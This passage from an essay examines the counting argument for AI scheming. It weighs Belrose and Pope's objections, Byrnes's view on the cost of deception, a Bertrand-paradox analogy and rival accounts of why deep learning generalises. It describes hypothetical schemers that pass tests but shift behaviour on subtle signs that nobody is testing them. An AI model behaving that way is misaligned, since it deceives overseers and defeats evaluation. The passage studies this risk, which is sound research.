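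Belrose and Pope also cite the success of deep learning as evidence that training favours networks that generalise as people want. But a schemer would do well on test data too, just as a network that recognises cows by the grass does well on photographs from farms, so good generalisation in the usual sense does not distinguish a schemer from an honest system. Their better argument rests on the finding that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, since a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is testing it. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he thinks this matters little if the AI is already good at long-term planning.

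The dispute was still going on in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compared it to a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random AI goal" is similarly undefined until we describe the process that produces it.

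A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare on almost any way of measuring the possibilities, unless someone had designed the measure to favour them. The author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments, and that evolution produces legs easily even though very few of the DNA sequences for something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Still, the author thought that counting provides *some* evidence, whereas Belrose and Pope's title says it provides none. The commenter agreed that nearly all the work is in finding out how training shapes goals. None of the accounts of generalisation can yet explain this, so they support neither 25% nor 0.1%.

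### What an advocate can defend

What someone can rationally advocate depends on which accounts they are comparing. They may prefer PAC-Bayes notation to the free energy because it is easier to compute, but they have no grounds for calling it the truer explanation of the same result. There are reasons to prefer simplicity bias to flat minima, because a risky prediction based on it succeeded for small networks, while the usual measures of flatness failed on new networks and gave the wrong ranking when researchers varied the amount of data. An advocate can reasonably claim that simplicity bias better explains why networks generalise at all. A researcher who still thinks flatness matters can reasonably study how training finds flat minima, while acknowledging that this is a bet.

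It is hard to defend the view that either the volume hypothesis or the implicit bias of gradient descent alone explains why deep learning generalises. The random-sampling experiments rule this out for small networks, but researchers can defend the claim that both contribute.

How much each contributes in the largest language models is unknown, because nobody can sample the weights of such a model until they fit its training data. This is the closest the accounts come to a real tie. Deutsch's charge of irrationality would apply to a researcher who insisted that gradient descent contributes most in these models while admitting that the evidence fits the opposite view equally well, but not to someone who offered this as a hypothesis and proposed a way to test it on larger networks than anyone has tried.
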